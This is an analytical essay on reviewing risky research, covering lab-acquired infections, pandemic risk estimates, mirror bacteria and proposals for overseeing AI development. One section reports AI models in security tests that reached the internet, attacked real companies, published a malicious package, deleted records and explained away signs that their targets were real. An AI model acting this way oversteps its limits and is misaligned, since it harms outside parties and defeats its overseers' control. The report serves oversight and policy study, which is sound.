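Four cases can't prove much, however, especially famous ones. Historians write about Cambridge because its success was surprising, and they would be unlikely to study a town whose ordinance deterred its only biotechnology company. The cases also differ in the strength of local universities, the supply of money and public opinion, so almost any theory could fit all four. And recombinant DNA turned out to be much safer than people had feared. If an early experiment had started an epidemic, relaxing the rules would now look reckless.

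A larger sample exists in Greater Boston, where Scheffler counts ninety communities that had passed recombinant DNA rules by 2024, at different times. Researchers could compare how many companies arrived before and after each ordinance with the numbers in towns that had none. The result would need careful interpretation, because towns often passed these rules to attract the industry. Since 2009 the Massachusetts Biotechnology Council, a trade group, has rated communities on how ready they are for biotechnology companies, and the clearest way to earn its top rating was to copy Cambridge's ordinance.

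## How much harm could review of research prevent?

Recombinant DNA turned out to be so safe that the rules on it probably prevented few accidents. Research on known pathogens has a worse record. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) reports 309 people who caught infections in laboratories, eight of whom died, and 16 escapes of pathogens from containment. These figures come from a search of journals, databases and news reports.

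Most of the infections posed little danger to the public. Half involved a single type of salmonella, and 109 of those belonged to one outbreak in American teaching and clinical laboratories. Some escapes were much more serious. In 2019 a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant, and 10,528 people caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease that usually affects livestock. The SARS virus escaped from laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004, after the epidemic had ended. The Beijing escape infected 11 people and exposed 747.

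These counts are certainly too low. Blacksell and colleagues found only three infections in Canada in almost 22 years. But Canada requires licensed laboratories to report infections, and *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine in six years, about eleven times as many per year. More than three quarters of the infections in the worldwide count occurred in the United States, probably because American laboratories publish more of their accidents. A newer search, *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025), found 712 infections, though it covers only three more years.

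Some laboratory infections go unrecorded because nobody knows where they began. A laboratory worker with flu, for example, may have caught it at work or on the bus. Scientists still disagree about whether COVID-19 began with a laboratory accident. If it did, that accident did far more harm than all the others combined.

### From one infection to a pandemic

No research accident is confirmed to have caused a pandemic, so researchers have to estimate the chance of one from the chances of the steps that would lead to it. The best-known estimate is by Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*. They considered experiments that try to make a deadly flu virus spread easily between people, and supported the funding pause that had just begun.

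Reports that American laboratories sent to the government about select agents recorded four infections between 2004 and 2010 in laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment. These occurred over 2,044 laboratory-years, a rate of about 0.2 percent per laboratory per year. A simulation suggested that an infected worker would have a 10 to 20 percent chance of starting an outbreak that escaped control, while simpler models gave estimates from 5 to 60 percent.

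Past flu pandemics infected 24 to 38 percent of the world's population. Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that 1 percent of infected people would die if the virus were much weakened, and 60 percent if it were as deadly as H5N1 appears to be in confirmed human cases. Multiplying these inputs gives the following range.

| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an infection per laboratory-year | 0.2% | 0.2% |
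| Chance that it spreads out of control | 5% | 60% |
| Chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year | 0.01% | 0.12% |
| Share of the world infected | 24% | 38% |
| Share of infected people who die | 1% | 60% |
| Deaths in a pandemic | 17 million | 1.6 billion |
| Expected deaths per laboratory-year | 1,700 | 1.9 million |

Lipsitch and Inglesby round the last line to between 2,000 and 1.4 million. They list the smallest pandemic as causing 2 million deaths, which seems to be a mistake, because their inputs give 17 million.

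They made another estimate using the accident record of the federal infectious-disease institute's laboratories. Staff there had three infections in 634,500 hours of high-containment work, or about one for every 100 years of full-time work. At that rate, each full-time worker would cause between 10,000 and more than 10 million expected deaths a year.

Lipsitch and Inglesby called these calculations illustrative and listed reasons they might be too high or too low. Most experiments of this kind take place in laboratories with extra precautions, which lowers the risk. But the 2,044 laboratory-years include laboratories at other containment levels, so the true infection rate at level 3 must be higher than 0.2 percent.

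### The virologist's reply

Ron Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam had made H5N1 spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. In his 2015 reply, *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, Fouchier pointed out that none of the reported American infections involved a virus. He therefore put the starting rate at less than one infection per 70,000 person-years of work.

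He then reduced this figure for each of his laboratory's precautions. He assumed that sealed cabinets, training and working in pairs made infections ten times less likely. Vaccination would prevent 65 percent of the remaining infections, and prompt antiviral treatment would prevent 80 percent of the rest. For a laboratory with ten staff, that meant less than one infection in a million years.

An infected worker would also be less likely to pass the virus on. Fouchier divided the chance by 100 because vaccinated and treated people shed less virus, by another 100 because the worker would be in quarantine, and by two because the virus had adapted to ferrets rather than people. He concluded that his laboratory would cause an infection that spread to someone else less than once in 33 billion years.

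Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, objected to nearly every step. Seeing no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years doesn't prove the rate is close to zero. By a standard statistical rule, the true rate could be as high as three divided by 2,044, or about 0.15 percent, which is not much lower than their original figure. They saw no data to support the factors of ten and 100, and estimated that vaccines and drugs together would make an infected worker five to eight times less infectious, not 100 times.

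Their best argument is that Fouchier's precautions protect only the people in his laboratory. In three incidents at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2014, material containing anthrax, Ebola or a dangerous bird flu left a high-containment laboratory because staff wrongly believed it was safe. The laboratory's sealed cabinets and trained staff could not protect whoever handled the material next.

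Fouchier is surely right that a careful laboratory is safer than an average one, but his final figure isn't credible. He multiplies the risk reductions from each precaution as if the precautions failed independently, but a single mislabelled tube could defeat all of them. He also weakened the case for his research by arguing that a virus adapted to ferrets may spread poorly among people. If so, the experiments are a less reliable guide to which natural viruses might cause a pandemic.

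### What happens when one input changes

The estimate is the product of its inputs, so a tenfold change in any of them changes the result tenfold. The table starts from a case near the lower end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range, with a 0.2 percent chance of infection, a 10 percent chance that the infection spreads, and 20 million deaths if it does.

| Change | Chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year | Expected deaths per laboratory-year |
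|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 5,000 | 4,000 |
| Infections are ten times rarer | 1 in 50,000 | 400 |
| The virus is ten times deadlier | 1 in 5,000 | 40,000 |
| Infection, spread and deadliness are all ten times lower | 1 in 500,000 | 4 |
| Fouchier's figure for infection and spread | 1 in 33 billion | 0.0006 |

These differences are huge, but they may not change whether review is worthwhile. In the earlier break-even example, review was justified if a project's expected harm was at least $367,000. American agencies value preventing a death at more than $10 million, so $367,000 is equivalent to less than 0.04 of a death. For a project that occupies one laboratory for a year, the estimate of 4,000 deaths would have to be about 100,000 times too high before review stopped being worthwhile. If all three inputs were ten times too high, the expected harm would still be about 100 times the break-even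 level.

That conclusion applies to very few experiments. It also depends on the earlier example's assumption that review removes 30 percent of the harm.

### The government's own assessment

During the funding pause, NIH hired a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the risks and benefits independently. *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) summarised the results for the federal biosecurity advisory board. The firm compared altered viruses with natural ones, trait by trait, and found that most alterations added little danger.

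The only combination of traits that gave a flu virus a greater pandemic risk than any known natural strain was the ability to spread as well as a pandemic strain and kill at least 5 percent of the people it infected. For bird flu, only making the virus spread more easily between people significantly raised the risk. Greater transmissibility also mattered for the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, though scientists then had no animal model in which to produce it. Drug resistance in seasonal or pandemic flu increased the harm only in rich countries, because poorer countries had few antiviral drugs.

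Casagrande also considered theft and sabotage. A member of the public who was secretly infected would be much more likely to start an outbreak than an infected laboratory worker, whose colleagues would be watching for symptoms. One such act every 50 to 200 years would be as dangerous as all the accidents. A reviewer who looked only at safety equipment could therefore miss about half the risk.

Gryphon could not say with any confidence how likely a pandemic was. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) explain in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk* that too much basic information was missing. The United States had no comprehensive record of laboratory accidents and near misses. They found only one set of measurements of human error from biological laboratories, so they had to borrow error rates from industries such as nuclear power and aerospace.

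*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* still infers from the firm's work a 0.002 to 0.1 percent chance each year that an accident in the United States would cause a pandemic. If America does a quarter of this research, as the paper assumes, the worldwide chance is 0.008 to 0.4 percent. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* cites a count of 14 laboratories that were working in 2017 on bird flu altered to spread between mammals. At Lipsitch and Inglesby's rate, those laboratories would have a combined chance of about 0.14 to 1.4 percent a year of causing a pandemic. The two worldwide ranges overlap, although neither rests on good data.

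The benefits are also in dispute. Casagrande judged some gain-of-function methods essential for developing coronavirus treatments, partly because scientists need animals that get sick the way people do. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) finds that research on modified pandemic pathogens has taught scientists how pathogens infect people and spread, but that experts don't broadly agree on how far it has led directly to vaccines.

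### Mirror life

Scientists asked for limits on mirror life research before anyone could make a mirror bacterium. Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids, while a mirror bacterium would use right-handed ones. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses and predators that limit the growth of ordinary bacteria might not be able to attack it either.

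In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. One of them, Kate Adamala, gave up a project to build a mirror cell. The group thought creating a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. It asked researchers not to try, and funders not to pay for it, unless new evidence showed it would be safe. It supported continued work on individual mirror molecules, which can't reproduce and may make longer-lasting drugs.

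Mirror bacteria do not exist, so there is no accident record from which to judge their danger, and the case for a limit rests on theory. But a limit would disrupt unusually little, because no laboratory would have to close, no patient is waiting for a mirror bacterium, and few scientists have built careers on making one. The rule would do the most harm if it were applied too broadly, for instance if a cautious committee refused a project on mirror proteins because the name sounded alarming.

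### AI models that attacked real systems

Reviewing research would prevent harm from a released model, such as a criminal using a public chatbot to plan a fraud, only if the review led the company to build something different. Until recently, harm during AI research itself was mostly hypothetical. But in the summer and autumn of 2026, several developers and a government institute disclosed that models under test had entered or attacked real outside systems.

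On July 21, OpenAI reported that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records of 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, which it describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each incident, a Claude model had a fictional target to break into and had been told that it had no internet access, but the test machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the contractor that built the tests.

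One model attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. Another published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed during the about one hour it was available. The model used what it obtained to enter a security company's systems. An unreleased research model broke into a company's application but stopped after concluding that the target was real. None of the organisations Anthropic reached had noticed anything.

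In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, which it had missed in its first search. It also said that the model in the first case had deleted some of the company's records. Anthropic found nothing else as serious in a wider search of about 481 million transcripts. It had treated the incidents mainly as operational failures, but later concluded that the models had also been reckless and had explained away evidence that the systems were real.

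Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the UK AI Security Institute's incident was different because its testers had deliberately given the model internet access. The model, Claude Mythos 5, took a series of unauthorised actions online, including submitting malicious code to a real software project. The institute said no harm resulted. Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests.

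The known damage was small compared with that of a serious cyberattack by people, and nobody is known to have been injured. The incidents matter more because they show that several of the world's best-funded laboratories failed to keep models inside their test environments, and that the people in charge often didn't know until they went back and looked. AI developers can at least search a written record of nearly everything a model did, which here included 481 million transcripts. Biologists have no comparable record to search for an accident such as a dropped tube.

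### Estimates of catastrophe from AI

Estimates of much worse outcomes rely mainly on judgment. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, in December 2024 put the chance of AI causing human extinction within 30 years at 10 to 20 percent. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, and the median answer was a 5 percent chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The 75 percent figure in Gan's model is not directly comparable to these estimates because it applies only if development proceeds at full speed.

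People with good forecasting records have been less worried than AI experts. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave a median 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the "superforecasters" gave 0.38 percent. But both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve, and the superforecasters underestimated it more.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that governments shouldn't base policy on any of these numbers. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from thousands of past fires, but there are no past extinctions by AI to count and no accepted theory for calculating the chance. Grace's survey gives another reason for caution, because the median rose to 10 percent when respondents were asked specifically about extinction or disempowerment caused by losing control of AI.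 That is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome, so it can't be more likely than all of them together.

These objections show that the estimates are unreliable, but not that the risk is low. A regulator who rejects all of them still has to decide whether to allow the research.

### How much of the harm would review remove?

None of these estimates measures how much review would improve the safety of the research. Past accidents suggest that a committee reading proposals would probably not prevent most accidents.

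| Accident | What went wrong | Would a review of the proposal have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| Foot-and-mouth virus escapes at Pirbright, England, 2007 | Old drains leaked | Unlikely, but a site inspection could have |
| Smallpox vials found at NIH, 2014 | Staff had forgotten them in cold storage | No, because nobody was proposing to use them |
| US military laboratories ship live anthrax, found in 2015 | The method for killing the spores didn't always work | Possibly, if reviewers had asked for proof |
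| Brucellosis in Lanzhou, 2019 | The factory used expired disinfectant | No |
| Anthropic's tests, 2026 | Machines were online by mistake | Only if reviewers had tested the connection |
| UK AI Security Institute's test, 2026 | Testers gave the model internet access | Quite possibly, because it was part of the plan |
| OpenAI's test, 2026 | Models found an unknown flaw | Unlikely, though reviewers could have required a second barrier |

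Even if a committee approves only excellent research plans, it can't stop a tired worker from making a mistake two years later. At least ten of the 16 escapes that Blacksell and colleagues found came from procedural errors, and none seems to have come from an experiment designed to make a pathogen more dangerous. Ritterson and Casagrande likewise found that human error was the largest source of risk. In their model, a worker was about 30 times more likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm than the exhaust fan was to fail.

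Review can also fail to prevent harm from a laboratory that reviewers have inspected. In 1978 smallpox escaped from a laboratory at the University of Birmingham and killed Janet Parker, a photographer who worked in the same building. A national advisory group had inspected the laboratory twice and let the work continue, although the facilities fell well below the required standard.

A possible exception is the flu epidemic of 1977, when a strain almost identical to one from the 1950s spread around the world. Some scientists suspect a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial. Fouchier says nobody knows what happened, but notes that researchers at the time worked with little containment and tested live strains on people. If a trial did start the epidemic, a reviewer could have prevented it by asking whether it was wise to give people a virus to which the young had no immunity.

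That example suggests that prior review is best at changing what is in the tubes, since reviewers can't do much about how often people drop them. If reviewers persuade a researcher to use a weakened strain, the same accident may hurt nobody. They can also require stronger containment. In Gryphon's model, work with pandemic flu at biosafety level 3 caused a tenth as many laboratory infections as work with seasonal flu at level 2. Raising the level of a project planned at too low a level might therefore remove most of its accident risk, but review might remove almost none of the risk from the many projects already in suitable laboratories.

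The same reasoning applies to AI tests. A reviewer probably couldn't have predicted how Claude Mythos 5 would behave, since Anthropic's own checks before release gave no warning of misconduct this severe. But a reviewer could have insisted that someone test whether the machines were offline. A paper form wouldn't have helped, because Anthropic believed they were offline and would have said so. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the tests as they ran could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

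For catastrophic risks, even a small reduction would be valuable. Suppose the chance that AI kills everyone is 5 percent, half of that risk arises during research, and review removes a tenth of that half. The total risk would fall by a quarter of a percentage point, or about 20 million expected deaths. If the chance is instead 0.38 percent, as the superforecasters estimated, the same review would still prevent about 1.5 million expected deaths. The assumption that review removes a tenth of the research risk is a guess, but researchers could gather some evidence on it. They could give experienced reviewers the original plans for past experiments, including the 2026 tests, without saying which ones went wrong, and count how many of the failures the reviewers would have prevented.

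## Can AI research be reviewed before it is done?

An AI researcher can think of an experiment in the morning, see the result that evening, and try dozens of variations before one works, whereas a virologist may spend years on one approved project. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on how the company's researchers use AI, found that experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026. Very large training runs are much rarer. A law that requires approval before research begins has to specify which of these activities needs it.

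### Small experiments and large runs

Much of the research that improves AI models needs little equipment. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, traced 36 technical innovations behind two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much computing power the original researchers used. About half came from work that used the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites this finding and knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size worldwide.

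That half of the innovations also used less than about 10²¹ operations each. Eight H100s running at 40 percent of their top speed would perform 10²¹ operations in about four days. They would need roughly 1,000 years to reach 10²⁶, the threshold in California's law. So nobody can train a frontier model on a small machine, and the data centres that can are expensive and hard to hide.

Barnett counted only the experiments in published papers, which leaves out failed attempts and the private work of companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. The computing power used for each innovation has also been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continue, the typical innovation in 2028 will need hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s, which would be much easier for regulators to notice.

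Researchers also have to repeat promising experiments at a larger scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind most current chatbots, with an older design it replaced. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the computing to reach a modest standard of performance, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. Extrapolating from tiny test models, the paper estimates that the advantage was about 77-fold at the scale of leading models in 2017. A small test can hide most of an idea's value, and a developer who wants to know whether the idea works in a frontier model will eventually need a lot of chips.

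Regulators can deal with small experiments indirectly, by checking large training runs. Someone could discover a better training method in secret on eight chips, but would need a large cluster to get the full benefit. Scher suggests that inspectors check the code for training on large clusters for new methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises a possible problem with this. Developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they kept building larger models. If large runs became slow to approve, researchers might look for methods that work well on small machines, and checks on large runs would then catch less.

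Reviewing one model can also shift research to others. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted research on its Astra model for security reasons, and computing for Astra-class experiments fell by 59 percent in a week. Increased computing for work on other models offset about 85 percent of the drop.

A regulator could avoid this by looking at a company's whole research budget. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every use of their chips and sort the work by whether it makes models more capable. Companies would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from the supposedly harmless category, and an outside auditor would check the figures. Dean and Larsen admit that many projects are hard to classify and that companies could game the basic version, though they think stronger auditing could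 keep the error to about 6 percent. Like a Canadian biosafety licence, this would cover the organisation rather than each project. It would show how fast a company was trying to advance, but not whether a particular experiment was dangerous.

If the law requires review only for large training runs, it must also define what triggers a review, and a compute threshold becomes less effective as training becomes more efficient. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed voluntary limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model can compress text after the first stage of its training. A company would promise not to cross each limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Replying for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) argues that pretraining loss is a useful measure but doesn't depend on the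 second stage, when models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss.

### Registering the researchers

Regulators could keep track of people instead. Scher reports estimates of the number of relevant researchers ranging from thousands, counting only technical staff at frontier companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer. Tens of thousands seems a reasonable middle figure. The select agent programme already clears about 8,600 people, so a register several times as large is at least conceivable.

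A register of AI researchers would do less good than the biological one. Clearance works for anthrax because the anthrax is kept in a locked room, while an AI researcher can rent chips from anywhere. A register of people also becomes less useful as AI systems take over the research, because a company can copy a model, unlike a human researcher. But Scher notes that close surveillance of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than that of people.

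### What a research plan can tell a reviewer

"Attention Is All You Need" introduced the Transformer in 2017 and tested it mainly on translation, using a single machine with eight chips. A careful review committee would have found nothing to worry about. The same design later made it possible to build models that can break into computer systems. Even if the committee had foreseen this, it is not obvious that it should have refused approval, since most of the benefits of modern AI came from the same experiment.

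Biosafety committees have this problem too, but they know which organism the researcher is starting with. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a survey of 25 AI researchers, 14 of whom ranked the automation of AI research as a serious or primary risk. Yet researchers in the survey doubted that anyone could define effective limits on it in advance, and one complained that a more concrete limit would have less to do with the actual danger.

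Reviewers can assess how an experiment will be carried out much better than they can predict the future of the field. They can ask whether the test machines are offline, who can copy the model's weights, and what would make the team stop.

Even these questions may require access to trade secrets. A rival could learn from a plan for a training run which methods work, so companies will resist giving it to a committee that might leak. *METR's Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows that outsiders can see such material but may be able to repeat little of it. METR examined internal data and interviewed staff, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. A reviewer with legal powers could work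 the same way, but the public would have to trust its judgment.

### Free speech

Some research is dangerous mainly because of what others could do with the published result. Scher lists review before publication as a possible control, and cites American laws that classify nuclear weapons designs by default and let the government suppress some patent applications. A law that did the same for AI papers would probably conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

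American courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, which means forbidding publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily blocked a magazine article on how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere. Computer code has some protection as well. In 1999 an appeals panel ruled that the government could not require a mathematician to get a licence before publishing encryption code. The court later withdrew that decision so more judges could hear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before they decided it.

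A condition of funding doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. In 1991 a federal court struck down a contract clause that let NIH control whether Stanford researchers could publish preliminary results on an artificial heart.

The government could more easily defend a rule on whether a company may train a model or connect it to the internet, because such a rule regulates conduct. It is less clear whether publishing a model's weights counts as speech. The leading companies already keep many of their best methods secret, so review before publication would mostly affect universities.

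### Ninety days in a fast field

The new American review body for dangerous biology is supposed to make its recommendations within 90 days. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 to selected partners on June 26, 2026. It had released GPT-6.1 Terra by October 28, when the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) wrote about it, and *Epoch AI's Our latest work* (2026) lists tests of GPT-6.2 Astra published on November 17. A committee that started reviewing GPT-5.6 on June 26 and spent 90 days on each model in turn would have been only a little over halfway through the second by November 17, when the third was already out.

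Companies develop several AI models at once, and a company that applied for approval while still preparing its data might lose no time. Review would cause delays when researchers changed their plans. A 90-day review is tolerable before a six-month training run, but impractical before a two-day experiment that depends on the results of the previous one.

Delay may also cost more in AI. In the earlier example of a $2 million project, a three-month review cost $50,000 in lost time. If the project lost half its value in a year instead of a tenth, the same review would cost $250,000, though much of that could be a private loss to the company.

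### How much research AI already does

AI systems now do a large share of the work that a committee would have to review. In September 2026 Anthropic published figures based on a sample of about 15,000 of its research tasks. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the figures, Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude led a task if it completed most of the work from a general request while a person supervised and approved the result. It did none of the measured work entirely on its own but at least collaborated on more than 90 percent. Claude also graded the tasks, so the exact percentages depend on its judgment of its own work.

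By mid-August, AI agents at OpenAI were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, in the company's November figures, the agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models. People still set the research priorities and decide whether to scale up a model.

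This help appears to be speeding up the research. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed much of the increase to AI. Its assessment drew on about 11 weeks of company data, so a careful outside review of even one company can take nearly as long as the 90 days allowed in biology.

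People already see very little of what the agents do. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for closer examination and sends about 50, or one in 2,000, to a person.

Public software projects show a similar strain. Bodkin and colleagues studied code changes at 224 organisations with AI projects. Between early 2024 and the middle of 2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183 percent. Human reviewers' comments per line fell by more than half, and by almost two thirds where there were signs that AI had written the code. Reviewers may have been writing about as many comments as before, since spreading the same number over 2.8 times as much code would cause a fall of about that size, but each line would still have received much less attention. People still formally reviewed most changes by contributors who didn't use bulk automation,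 so a rule that only required someone to approve each change would not have revealed the decline.

### Could AI do the reviewing?

An AI reviewer could read each proposed experiment in minutes and pass only the worrying ones to people. Suppose a company starts 10,000 experiments a week, one of which is seriously dangerous, and a person needs two hours to assess each. Reviewing them all would take 500 full-time staff. If an AI reviewer wrongly flagged 1 percent of the harmless experiments, people would have about 100 false alarms a week to check, which would take five staff. But if it also missed one in five dangerous experiments, about ten a year would go ahead without human review.

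These numbers are invented, and the rate of missed dangers is the hardest to measure. An AI reviewer may have the same blind spots as the AI that designed the experiment, especially if one company trained both. Researchers or their agents could also learn which descriptions pass review. Bodkin and colleagues argue that AI review can't replace human understanding until someone has proved it adequate. Regulators could test an AI reviewer with deliberately flawed proposals, as they could an ethics board. Bodkin and colleagues cite a similar idea for testing whether a company's monitoring would detect an AI system sabotaging its research.

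Automated sorting looks good enough to use on small experiments now, because otherwise nobody is likely to review them. Human review is cheap compared with a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so there is little reason to leave it out of such runs.

### The main proposals

Scher lists 28 ways to check whether people are obeying restrictions on AI research. They are meant to enforce an international halt, a much stricter aim than ordinary review. Under a halt, inspectors would have to find governments and companies determined to cheat, and one hidden project might defeat the purpose. Ordinary review can still work if a few projects evade it, so it doesn't need some of the harsher methods, such as lie detectors and sting operations. Several of the others could be useful.

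The table compares three of these with two proposals from other researchers.

| Proposal | What it would catch | Precedent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registering research plans | Risky experiments that researchers openly propose | Ethics boards and drug trials | Plans reveal little about what a result will enable |
| Resident inspectors | Unsafe practice, and work that departs from the plan | American nuclear power plants | A few people can't follow thousands of AI agents |
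| Automated code review | Risky methods in the code itself | Software that scans for bugs and security flaws | People or AI systems could fool it or avoid it |
| External audits | False safety claims and poor security | Company accounts | Auditors may depend on the company they audit |
| Comprehension audits | Teams that don't understand what their AI systems built | Licensing exams for nuclear operators | Nobody has tried them at a frontier company |

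Registration mainly stops honest people from doing something dangerous by accident. Scher points out that it also makes dishonesty easier to punish, because someone who runs an unregistered experiment can't easily claim to have misunderstood the rules. Registration suits large runs best, since one plan can cover months of work. For smaller experiments, a team could register a series at once, such as 500 variations of a method on small offline models, and return to the reviewers only to go beyond those limits.

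The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. A reactor changes slowly, so an inspector can get to know it well. An inspector at an AI company would have to choose what to look at, but could still notice, for example, that test machines were online when the research plan had described them as offline. *Anthropic's Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the company's plan to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk teams. This would come close to resident inspection, except that the evaluators could not order the company to stop and the company could presumably end the arrangement.

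Unlike the other proposals, automated code review could report a violation without showing the code to any outsider. That would remove much of the trade-secret objection. Inspectors would still have to confirm that the company ran the check every time and had not replaced it with a more lenient one, and Scher considers this difficult.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that external auditors examine a whole company, including its security and the models it uses only in-house. It defines four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditors. The paper recommends the second, which gives auditors more access to private information, as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Only the fourth would let auditors rule out serious deception by the company, and neither the third nor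 the fourth is feasible yet. Because an audit can go out of date within days when a company changes its models, the paper recommends continuous monitoring between the deeper assessments. It also recommends rules that stop companies from choosing auditors for their leniency.

Comprehension audits are meant to guard against AI systems doing research that nobody at the company understands. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work on tasks for at least 16 hours, so a model may produce a great deal before anyone looks. Under the plan from Bodkin and colleagues, independent experts would choose a piece of work, such as a new training method, and question the responsible team at short notice for perhaps 90 minutes. The team could not use AI to answer. At least one member would have to understand each important part, though nobody would have to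 explain why the model behaves as it does, since the whole field struggles with that. If the team failed, it would have to stop developing that piece of work and hold back any release that depended on it until the team understood the work well enough.

The auditors would need to examine only a sample of projects. If 25 percent of a company's projects would fail an audit, the chance that 17 chosen at random would all pass is less than 1 percent (0.75^17), so 17 audits every three months would almost certainly reveal a widespread problem. If only 5 percent would fail, the same confidence would require 90 audits, so the auditors would have to look for warning signs instead of choosing projects at random. It could also be hard to find enough auditors, because they would need to know about as much as the researchers they question.

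These audits happen after at least some of the work is done, so they can't replace approval of a dangerous experiment before it starts. A team could also understand its code perfectly and still be wrong about what the trained model will do. But the audits would give the company a reason to keep its staff informed, and a regulator needs someone who can answer its questions. Without informed staff, a committee reviewing the next research plan might be reading a document that an AI system wrote about work that only AI systems had examined.

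## What has review done to AI work so far?

Nobody has tried most of these proposals at an AI company, but Stanford University has run something close to an ethics board for AI research since 2020. Researchers must complete its Ethics and Society Review before they can receive grants from the university's AI institute. The review therefore works much like a condition of public funding, although the university set the rule itself. Unlike an IRB, the review panel considers harm to people outside the study.

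*ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the first year, when the panel reviewed 41 proposals. Applicants wrote about a page on how their project might affect society, particular groups and other countries, and how its design would reduce the risks. The institute first chose the projects it wanted to fund, so the panel didn't spend time on the rest. At least two academics then read each proposal. The panel asked applicants for a further response on all six large proposals and ten of the 35 smaller ones, and eventually supported all 41. It could have recommended against a project, but the institute made the final decision.

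One team wanted to build AI tutors. The panel asked whether schools would use them to replace teachers, and whether a system rewarded for keeping students engaged would neglect those most likely to drop out. The team promised to design the tutors for classrooms with a teacher present and to test them on diverse groups of students. The panel asked less of a second team, which planned a device to measure stress at work. Employers or repressive governments could use the device for surveillance, and the panel accepted a promise to explain its privacy features in every paper. That may influence other researchers, but it won't stop an employer from using the device to monitor staff.

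The table gives the commonest concerns in the 35 smaller proposals.

| Concern | Proposals where researchers raised it | Proposals where the panel added it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative data or users | 18 | 6 |
| Leaving affected people out of the design | 13 | 8 |
| Dual use | 10 | 8 |
| Harm to society in general | 10 | 5 |
| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |

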